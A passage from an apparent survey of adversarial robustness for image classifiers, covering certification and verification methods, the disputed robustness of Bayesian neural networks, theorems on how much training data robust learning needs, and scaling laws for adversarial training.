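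The original classifier also has to classify very noisy images. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 28, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.64. The linear example showed a similar gap between random and chosen changes. Raising σ increases the radius for given vote shares, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so the winning class's share tends to fall. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original classifier may still have adversarial examples well inside the radius.

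### Exact verification and bound propagation

Verification starts from an existing network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A tiny example is enough to show how it works. Suppose the perturbation is a single number t between −1 and 1, and the network computes

score = 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

where a positive score means the correct class. The two ReLU terms always add up to the absolute value of t, so the score never falls below 0.5 and every perturbation fails.

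Bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The simplest version treats each quantity separately. Each ReLU term here lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the perturbation must fail, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which is impossible for any value of t. A tighter version tracks how each term depends on t. Over this range, ReLU(t) never exceeds (1 + t)/2 and ReLU(−t) never exceeds (1 − t)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5, which proves that the perturbation must fail.

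An exact verifier splits the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. When t is positive the score is 1.5 − t, and when t is negative it is 1.5 + t. Each case is linear, so a solver can find its lowest score exactly. If that score is below zero, the solver has also found an adversarial example. The number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input sign the perturbation can change, so fifty such units allow up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers discard many of these without examining them, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

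Simple range propagation takes little more computation than running the network, but the bounds get looser with each layer, and in a deep network the final bounds are often too loose to prove anything. The tighter version traces each unit's range back through all the earlier layers, which takes more computation as networks get deeper and wider. A larger perturbation budget makes both versions looser, because it leaves more ReLU signs undecided. A verifier can recover precision by splitting on some of the undecided units, but then the computation grows exponentially again.

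In the example, the simple method gave no certificate for an input whose prediction no perturbation could change. Any incomplete method can fail to certify a robust input, including a Lipschitz certificate with an overestimated L. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Current certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (2026) introduces a Lipschitz network that scales to a billion parameters and compares it with earlier designs. The table gives some of the results for those earlier designs. The three certified columns are for ℓ2 budgets on the 0–1 pixel scale. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

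| Test set | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL (2023) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL (2023) | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet (2024) | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

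BRONet does better than these on every measure except certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where AOL's 49.0% from 2022 is still higher. Progress at the larger radii has evidently been slow on that dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet certifies 121 of every 1,000 images at the largest radius and labels another 291 correctly without a certificate. Some of those 291 probably have adversarial examples within that radius, but the table can't show how many.

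These budgets are smaller than the ones used in attack benchmarks. The largest, 108/255 (0.42), is a little under the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The difference is much greater for the ℓ∞ norm. A change to a CIFAR-10 image can be 55 times as large in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, so an ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about 1.9/255 and gives no guarantee at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Subtracting 49% from the 73.7% at the top of the ℓ∞ leaderboard therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

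### A theorem about average gradients

Some proofs cover only certain perturbations. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that Bayesian neural networks become immune to attacks that follow the gradient. These networks have a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of the single set of weights that ordinary training produces. The posterior favours weights that fit the training data. A prediction is the average output of many networks sampled from the posterior. An FGSM attack on such a model averages the sampled networks' loss gradients and takes the sign of the average.

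The theorem states that this average gradient is zero at almost every point where data can occur. It assumes infinitely wide networks, unlimited data and training that reaches zero loss. The average must be over the exact posterior, and the prior (the distribution over weights before training) must not favour any weights over others. The possible inputs must also form a smooth surface (the data manifold) inside the space of all pixel values.

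Suppose two pixels are equal in every image of a dataset. Networks that fit the data perfectly must agree wherever the two pixels are equal, but the data don't constrain them where the pixels differ. One network's score might rise when the first pixel is brighter than the second, while another's falls. An attacker with access to only one of these networks could exploit its slope. If the posterior contains both networks in equal proportion, their slopes cancel when their scores are averaged.

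The general argument has the same structure. A perfectly trained network has the same loss everywhere on the manifold, so its loss gradient has no component along the manifold. (If the data filled the whole input space, the gradient would be zero for every perfectly trained network.) For each network with a nonzero gradient, Carbone and colleagues constructed another that agrees with it on all the data but has the opposite gradient. Both networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior weight under a flat prior.

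This argument had a gap, because the existence of an opposite for every network doesn't guarantee that the posterior gives the two groups equal total weight. In their extension, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers acknowledge that the earlier paper had only conjectured the cancellation, and they prove it by another route. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent normal priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a model whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training points. If all the data lie on a flat subspace, a tiny step at right angles to that subspace leaves these similarities unchanged, so the slope of the average prediction in that direction is exactly zero.

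The new proof works for any number of training points, but it makes the strong assumption that the data lie on a flat subspace. Photographs presumably lie on a curved manifold, and for that case the researchers offer only a plausible argument that the cancellation holds approximately. The variance of the individual networks' slopes also generally stays above zero, so a sampled network can be vulnerable even where the average has no slope.

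Even if every assumption held, the result would be weaker than a certificate. Suppose the score for the correct class is 0.5 − 50t², where t is the distance from the data. At t = 0 the slope is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the score reaches zero at t = 0.1, so a change of 0.11 gives a wrong prediction. The zero gradient describes only one point, so it doesn't limit how far the score falls nearby, as a Lipschitz constant would. Attackers commonly start PGD from a random position inside the budget. This would avoid the flat point, because the position is almost certainly off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't apply. An attacker could also compute a perturbation on one sampled network and try it on the average, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

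The theorem gives no estimate of how small the average gradient should be for finite networks. Bortolussi and colleagues measured it on a synthetic problem with two inputs, where all the data lay on a line. In their best setting, the Bayesian network's average slope at right angles to the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden units and 0.013 with 512, compared with 0.43 and 0.12 under ordinary training. The slope shrinks with width but isn't zero, and even a tiny gradient can be enough for FGSM, which uses only the sign.

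### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks in practice?

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They approximated the posterior with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) or variational inference (VI). HMC is close to exact but takes a lot of computation, while VI fits a simpler distribution. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and used 250 sampled networks for each of 500 images. PGD ran for 15 steps. As a control, the team moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table shows accuracy after each attack.

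| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random changes fooled the networks more often than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. The team took this to confirm that the gradients had cancelled, but a broken attack would produce the same result. It also shows that the networks had adversarial examples that PGD missed. On MNIST with HMC, the random control fooled the network on at least 12% more of the images than PGD did. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell how close a real network is to the theoretical limit.

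The 2022 extension reports lower figures and adds an ordinary network for comparison. On MNIST, at the same budget of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for VI and 33.4% for ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, at a budget of 0.05, the figures were 63.9%, 58.1% and 41.0%. However, the Bayesian networks were less accurate on clean images. On MNIST, the HMC network scored 91.4% and the ordinary one 98.4%.

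The extension also includes a gradient-free attack, ZOO, which was much less effective against the Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. The HMC networks were again the most resistant. This is some evidence that the resistance goes beyond white-box gradient attacks, but ZOO still relies on an estimate of the gradient, which it computes from differences between the network's outputs at neighbouring points. If the average prediction is flat around the image, or so confident that its probabilities round to 0 and 1, those differences vanish too. A search that takes large random steps, such as Square Attack, would have been a more independent test.

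*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) traced the apparent robustness to errors in the published code. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, which the attacker is trying to change. It also applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the attack was optimising against a distorted version of the network's output. The logits were also so large that many gradients came out as zero, a case of gradient masking.

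With these errors corrected, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for VI, compared with the 97.0% and 93.8% originally reported. These results aren't directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 and the original tests allowed only 0.1. The larger limit would have lowered accuracy further even if neither test had contained coding errors.

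Fashion-MNIST gives a better comparison because both teams used a budget of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% accuracy for HMC under PGD, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% on an HMC network they trained themselves. The architectures differ, so the coding errors may not account for the whole gap. But an ordinary network with the same architecture as Feng's scored 8.0%, so Bayesian averaging gave no visible protection. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either. Their attack needed only 10 sampled networks per step.

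Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem in the infinite limit, but they say it doesn't seem to explain the experimental results. That is a fair reading, because the resistance disappeared once the attacks followed the right gradient. More recent work on Bayesian defences has moved away from relying on averaging alone. For example, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains its networks on attacked inputs and tests them against attacks that include a stronger one designed by Feng's team. It is still unknown whether near-exact averaging would help in much larger networks, because HMC takes so much computation that Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

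## Theorems on how much training data robustness needs, and their tests

Adversarial perturbations can fail on nearly all of a network's training images and still succeed on many of its test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this with a network they adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Under PGD, the network classified almost the whole training set correctly, but its accuracy on the test set was 47%. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the drop from training to test accuracy appeared only under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% on the test digits and not much higher on the training digits.

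One possible explanation is that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough to learn accurate classification but too few to learn robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a simple kind of artificial data, robust classification needs more training examples than accurate classification does.

### The Gaussian model

The data have d input values and two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The classes have opposite means, θ and −θ, and each input is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

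x = yθ + σz, where z is standard normal

The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learning algorithm has to estimate θ from n labelled training points.

If σ is at most c₁d^(1/4), one training point (x, y) is enough to achieve a clean error of at most 1% with high probability, using the linear classifier with weights w = yx.

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations can cost much more. If the weights are instead the average of yx over n training points, the robust error is at most 1%, with high probability, when

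n ≥ 1, for ε ≤ ¼ d^(−1/4)

n ≥ c₂ε²√d, for ¼ d^(−1/4) ≤ ε ≤ ¼

The main theorem is a lower bound that covers every learning method, including neural networks with unlimited computation. It assumes that σ = c₁d^(1/4) and that the entries of θ are independent standard normal numbers. The expected robust error is then at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d

A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so no method does noticeably better than that with this little data. The constants are universal, but the theorems don't give their values, and c₂ may differ between the two bounds. For a fixed ε, one training point is therefore enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √d.

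An example with 10,000-dimensional inputs shows why robustness needs more data. Suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 6, and the classifier is trained on a single point. Each weight is then the correct entry plus an error of typical size 6. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it is negative only about 0.3% of the time. The errors in the weights are much larger than the correct entries, but they are unrelated to the noise in the new input, so their contributions mostly cancel.

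An attacker can make the same errors add up. As in the linear example at the start, the largest drop in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 48,500, and most of it comes from the errors. At ε = 0.25 the attack lowers the score by about 12,100, which makes it negative on average, and robust accuracy is 28%. If the weights equalled θ, their absolute values would sum to 10,000, the score would fall by only 2,500, and practically every perturbation would fail.

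Averaging over n training points divides the typical error in each weight by √n. The table shows how many points this takes if σ grows as 0.6 × d^(1/4):

| Inputs, d | σ | Points for 1% clean error | Points for 1% robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 1 | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 1 | about 170 |

The proof of the lower bound constructs an attack that works against any classifier. The best estimate of θ from the training data, z̄, is the average of yx multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given only these data, new inputs of the positive class are centred on z̄ and those of the negative class on −z̄, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts z̄ from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones. Both classes are then centred on zero, so no classifier can separate them. The attack stays within the budget if no entry of z̄ exceeds ε in absolute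 value, which is likely when n is small because the entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). The attack uses one perturbation per class and needs no access to the classifier, so it would also succeed as a transfer attack.

This lower bound can be far below the number of points that averaging needs. In the example with 100 million inputs, a more exact version of the bound shows that 6 training points are too few, whereas averaging takes about 170. With 10,000 inputs and σ = 6, the bound doesn't rule out learning from a single point. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 inputs, so the theorem is better evidence that a gap can exist than of how large it is for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the bound may not apply if real images have less noise relative to the signal, or if the learning method has built-in knowledge about θ, as convolutional layers have about images.

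### Binary inputs and thresholding

The paper's second kind of data resembles MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Every input value is +1 or −1. Each of the two classes has a template of d signs, and the two templates are opposites. Each input value matches its class template with probability ½ + τ. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training point is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

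Linear classifiers still need many more points to be robust, on the order of ε²d/log d, and none has a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. When ε is close to τ, linear classifiers again need about √d points, up to a logarithmic factor.

Thresholding the inputs before classification removes the need for this extra data. It replaces every value of zero or more with +1 and every negative value with −1. A perturbation of 0.9 can lower a value from 1 to 0.1, but the threshold restores it to 1. For any ε below 1, the classifier therefore receives the same values with and without the attack, and one training point gives a robust error of at most 1%. So two datasets can be equally easy to classify accurately but differ by a factor of about √d in the data needed for robustness.

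### Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. Each subset had equal numbers of images per class and contained all the smaller subsets. They tested the networks against 20-step PGD. For every subset size and test budget, they plotted the best accuracy among networks that differed in training budget and, on SVHN, in size. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, and training with the largest budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget.

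On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. This is partly true by definition, because a network's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy. The SVHN curves are more informative, because clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The later images evidently still improved robustness when they added little to clean accuracy.

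To test thresholding on MNIST, the team replaced the first convolutional layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The networks then needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a test budget of 0.1, adding the filters to an ordinarily trained network gave nearly the best robustness known in 2018.

The first filter has a zero gradient for any pixel below its threshold. With the threshold and the test budget both at 0.1, the zero gradient is accurate for a black pixel, since no allowed change gets through the filter. At larger budgets some changes would get through and PGD could miss them, so those results are less reliable. On CIFAR-10 the filters made no significant difference, which fits the theory because photographs contain many intermediate values. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore work because the pixels are nearly binary.

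### A setting that needs exponentially many training points

In the Gaussian model, the number of training points needed for robustness grows as √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a case in which this number grows exponentially with d. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates is +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

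Perfect clean accuracy requires no training data, because the sign of the last input always gives the label. But a perturbation of size δ can set that input to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the other inputs, which requires knowing φ. Such a classifier exists. It applies φ to the signs of the first d − 1 inputs and is correct under any perturbation smaller than 1.

The difficulty is learning φ. The theorem averages over every possible rule, and for most of them the labels follow no pattern, so the label of a combination missing from the training data can only be guessed. For 50,000 training points, the construction uses 23 inputs, 22 of which determine the label. Those 22 inputs have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data contain at most 1.2% of them, so no learning method can exceed 50.6% average robust accuracy. Reaching 99% would require seeing 98% of the combinations,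 which would take about 16 million random training points, and each additional input doubles that number.

A second theorem gives an upper limit on the data needed. Suppose that each of an input's d coordinates lies between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is always correct under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to δ. Then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training points are enough for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at a budget of δ/2. Points from different classes are at least 2δ apart, so if a test point has a training point of its own class within δ, a perturbation of δ/2 can't bring it closer to the wrong class. Even with d = 10 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 370 billion points.

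Photographs follow patterns that a random rule lacks, so the exponential data requirement may not apply to them. But the construction shows that learning a robust classifier can require an unrealistic amount of data, even when a perfectly robust one exists and high accuracy on unperturbed inputs is easy to achieve.

### Certified accuracy and the size of the training set

Prach and Lampert also ran tests on real images, mainly with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose certificates guarantee that no adversarial example within the ℓ2 budget of 36/255 was missed. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes through smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 fitted a similar S-shaped curve, with slow gains when accuracy was near chance or near 100%.

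More computation on a fixed training set helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training continued. After long enough training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one had similar certified accuracy, so the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images helped less than they do for clean accuracy.

Prach and Lampert saw further gains when they trained on up to a million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, but the gains eventually diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. Another team's more carefully designed network reached 78.1% with a million generated images, compared with about 62% for Prach and Lampert's network on the original 50,000 images. That team had filtered its images using a model trained on 940 million other images, so the extra data included information from far outside CIFAR-10.

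Some of the gain from more data could come from tighter certificates instead of greater robustness. Two further experiments suggest that the networks were not the main obstacle. After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual budget, but did much worse on test images. The other experiment varied only the loss function in one architecture. One version reached 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, and another reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified. The architecture could generalise well without robustness and fit the training data robustly, but no version did both.

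The researchers also looked for a counterpart to the tiny last input in their construction. They split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of the components and trained new networks on what was left:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
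|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 are barely visible, but an ordinary network classifies 85% of test images correctly from them alone. The robust network does no better from these components than guessing among ten classes, because a small perturbation can erase them. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint features that help clean accuracy but are useless for robustness.

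CIFAR-10 only partly resembles the construction. In the construction, an ordinary classifier without the tiny input would have to guess the label of any combination it hadn't seen, but on CIFAR-10 an ordinary network still reaches 91% accuracy without the faint components. The stronger components therefore carry plenty of information that generalises, and why networks can't use more of it robustly is an open question.

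Copying the nearest neighbour's label, as in the second theorem, is impractical. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions, based on how distances between images shrink as the dataset grows. Finding a neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would then take at least 10³¹ images.

### When adversarial training raises robust error

If robustness needs more data than accuracy, adversarial training on a small dataset may do little good. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it can even leave a classifier with a higher robust error than ordinary training would.

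In their model, one input carries the signal and equals +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the class. The other d − 1 inputs are pure noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the signal, by less than r/2, so the correct class always remains recognisable. (The result also holds for an ℓ1 budget of the same size.) There are fewer training points than noise inputs, and training finds the linear classifier with the largest margin on the training points, after perturbation if training is adversarial. The robust error is then

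Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) )

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The margin by which the noise inputs alone separate the training points by chance is γ, typically about σ√((d − 1)/n). In the formula, robust error rises steadily with the training budget ε_train.

With few points and many inputs, some combination of noise inputs will separate the training classes by chance. Adversarial training weakens the real signal in the training data, so the classifier relies more on these coincidences, which are useless on new data. For 1,000 inputs, 50 training points, r = 6, σ = 1 and a test budget of 2.5, the formula gives approximately these figures:

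| Training | Clean error | Predictions the attack can change | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

The attack changes fewer predictions after adversarial training, but many of the unchanged predictions are already wrong, so robust accuracy is lower.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could black out one 2×2 square of pixels anywhere in the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets and a lower one on large subsets. They tested every position of the square, so they could not miss an adversarial example. For training, they used a faster search over a few promising positions. A more thorough search during training increased robust error when data were scarce.

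They also trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker brightened or darkened the bird. Adversarial training hurt robustness with fewer than about 200 training images and helped with more. With 20 images, stopping training early narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. Robust error was still 33.5% after adversarial training, compared with 29.1% after ordinary training.

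These attacks directly remove information about the object, while ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations are spread over the whole image. The results therefore don't show that adversarial training would backfire against small ℓ∞ perturbations, even on small datasets. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues also compares the data needed for clean and robust accuracy, whereas Clarysse and colleagues compared two training methods on robust error alone.

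### Clean performance of robust models

Two further papers examine how robust models perform on clean inputs as the training set grows. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares a robust and a standard linear classifier on Gaussian data. In the simplest case, inputs have mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, with noise σ. The weights can't exceed a fixed size W, and the loss is the negative of the score for the correct class. The gap is the robust classifier's clean test loss minus the standard classifier's.

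If ε is below μ, the gap first widens and later shrinks to zero. It widens at least as long as

n < max( 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this covers roughly the first 6 training points at ε = 0.5 and the first 18 at ε = 0.9. If ε is above μ, the gap keeps widening toward a finite limit. Chen and colleagues proved a similar pattern for binary inputs, where the gap also oscillates around its overall trend.

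The gap in this loss can widen without the gap in clean accuracy widening, because the loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified inputs rise. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, the loss gap widens until n reaches at least 54, but both classifiers already label practically every clean input correctly after 10 training points.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) reports that, in the same model, the robust classifier's own clean loss falls steadily with more data when ε is small and eventually rises when ε is at least μ. For ε slightly below μ, the paper reports a "double descent", in which the loss falls, rises and then falls again.

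That last result depends on a formula for the robust classifier that appears to be wrong. For a given input, let u be the average of its value times the label over the training data. The formula gives this input the weight W · sign(u − ε · sign(u)), which has the opposite sign to u whenever |u| < ε. But robust training maximises w·u − ε|w|, where w is the input's weight. For u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the formula's weight of −1 gives −1.5, while the best weight, zero, gives 0.

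This correction halves the gap in Chen and colleagues' theorem at every n, but the gap still widens and shrinks at the same points. The double descent disappears, because for any ε below μ the robust classifier's clean loss now falls steadily with more data. For ε above μ, the loss still rises eventually, as the classifier learns to ignore every input.

Min and colleagues also prove a result about clean accuracy without using the formula. Points of the two classes lie in columns, at heights +μ and −μ, and the classifier chooses a boundary height for each column. In a column with no training data, the boundary stays at zero, which classifies the clean points of both classes correctly. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. An attacker could move a training point from +0.1 down to −0.2, so robust training lowers that column's boundary to −0.2. The other class's clean point, at −0.1, is then misclassified.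 For ε between 2μ and ½, every additional training point raises the expected clean error. However, the allowed regions around the two classes overlap at these budgets, so no classifier could be robust, and the untrained boundary was right only because the model placed it at zero. For ε below 2μ, the clean error is zero regardless of the number of training points.

Their simulations provide some evidence that more data can also do harm at smaller budgets. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with μ = σ = 1 and ε up to 0.5, the robust classifier's clean error fell with more data after the first three points. For ε between 0.7 and 1, the error rose before falling, and above 1 it kept rising. For a support vector machine on two inputs, each with a mean of 1, clean loss rose with more data at ε = 0.7, even though the attacker could not move either class mean across the boundary.

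## Comparisons of models trained on small and very large datasets

Larger training sets make gradient attacks fail more often mainly when networks are trained adversarially, and even then each further gain takes much more data than the last. Networks with ordinary training remain easy to attack even when trained on far more images.

### Ordinary training

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary networks on nested subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, up to the full 50,000 or 60,000 images. For larger training sets, they added images from a generative network and mixed in real ones to protect clean accuracy. They attacked each network with FGSM, FGSM with a random starting step, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm ℓ2 attack. They measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

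As the training sets grew, clean accuracy improved on all three datasets, while resistance to the attacks first fell and then rose. The rise began earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10. It also began later for the Carlini–Wagner attack than for the others. With enough data, nearly all the attacks failed. Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict only when data are limited.

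The late rise in resistance may only mean that the attacks failed to find perturbations that would have worked. As the training set grew, the softmax probabilities came close to 1 and the loss gradient shrank toward zero. Multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect. Overconfident logits can mask gradients even when training has no component that hides them, which weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that the absence of such a component in ordinary training shows the resistance was real. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the softmax, but it has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so a thorough search should find some change that alters the prediction. If it failed on nearly every image, either the search stopped early or the team imposed a size limit, and the paper doesn't report settings for either.

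The same paper's test of network width adds to the doubt. Wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better and had smaller gradients, but they did no better against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sun and colleagues concluded that the extra resistance from width wasn't real.

They also found that networks were generally easier to attack when the images were larger, although most attacks did well on very small images too. Networks that had to distinguish more classes were easier to attack, but each added class brought its own training images, so the amount of data grew with the number of classes.

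Later tests with a stronger attack and more data found no such late rise. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) ran AutoAttack on ordinary networks, including some pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times the size of the usual ImageNet training set. All of them had similarly poor robustness. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

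Pre-training on a large dataset can make a network easier to attack. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) compares networks trained from scratch on smaller datasets with networks that started from ordinary ImageNet training. On most of the datasets, the pre-trained networks were more accurate on clean images but less accurate under a ten-step PGD attack.

### Unlabelled and generated training images

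Adversarial training can also use images that nobody has labelled. A common loss for it, TRADES, has two parts:

loss = error on the clean image + β × difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images

Only the error on the clean image requires a label. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can supply labels for unlabelled ones. Alternatively, the network can first learn from a task that needs no labels, such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and then train adversarially on the labelled images.

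*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests how the amount of unlabelled data affects this kind of pre-training. Increasing the pre-training set from 30,000 to 150,000 images raised robust accuracy by 0.97 percentage points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Most of the robustness came from the adversarial training that followed pre-training.

Labelled images from another dataset can help more. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with adversarial pre-training. An outside researcher attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, which lowered the figure to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. This was 7.1 points above the baseline without adversarial pre-training, even though the baseline had faced a weaker attack.

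Ordinary pre-training also helps if adversarial training follows it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that starting from a fully trained ordinary network improved both clean and robust accuracy across architectures, but that starting from one pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k brought no additional benefit.

The largest training sets for CIFAR-10 now consist mostly of generated images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images resembling the original training images of a given class, so each new image comes with a label. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the statistics match.

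### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the number of training images, their quality and the size of the network affect robustness. They adversarially trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of three generators, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

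Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss L on test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Poorer images raise E. They also lower B, so adding more of them removes less of the loss. The team fitted the basic formula to 40 training runs with the best images, and fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three other datasets. The fitted formula predicted the results on two further datasets well.

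A second fit converts loss into accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The formulas give these predictions:

| Parameters | Training images | FID | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 10 million | 1.65 | 61.6% |
| 267 million | 10 million | 1.65 | 65.1% |
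| 267 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 70.8% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 6.79 | 65.0% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 0 | 74.3% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 89.8% |

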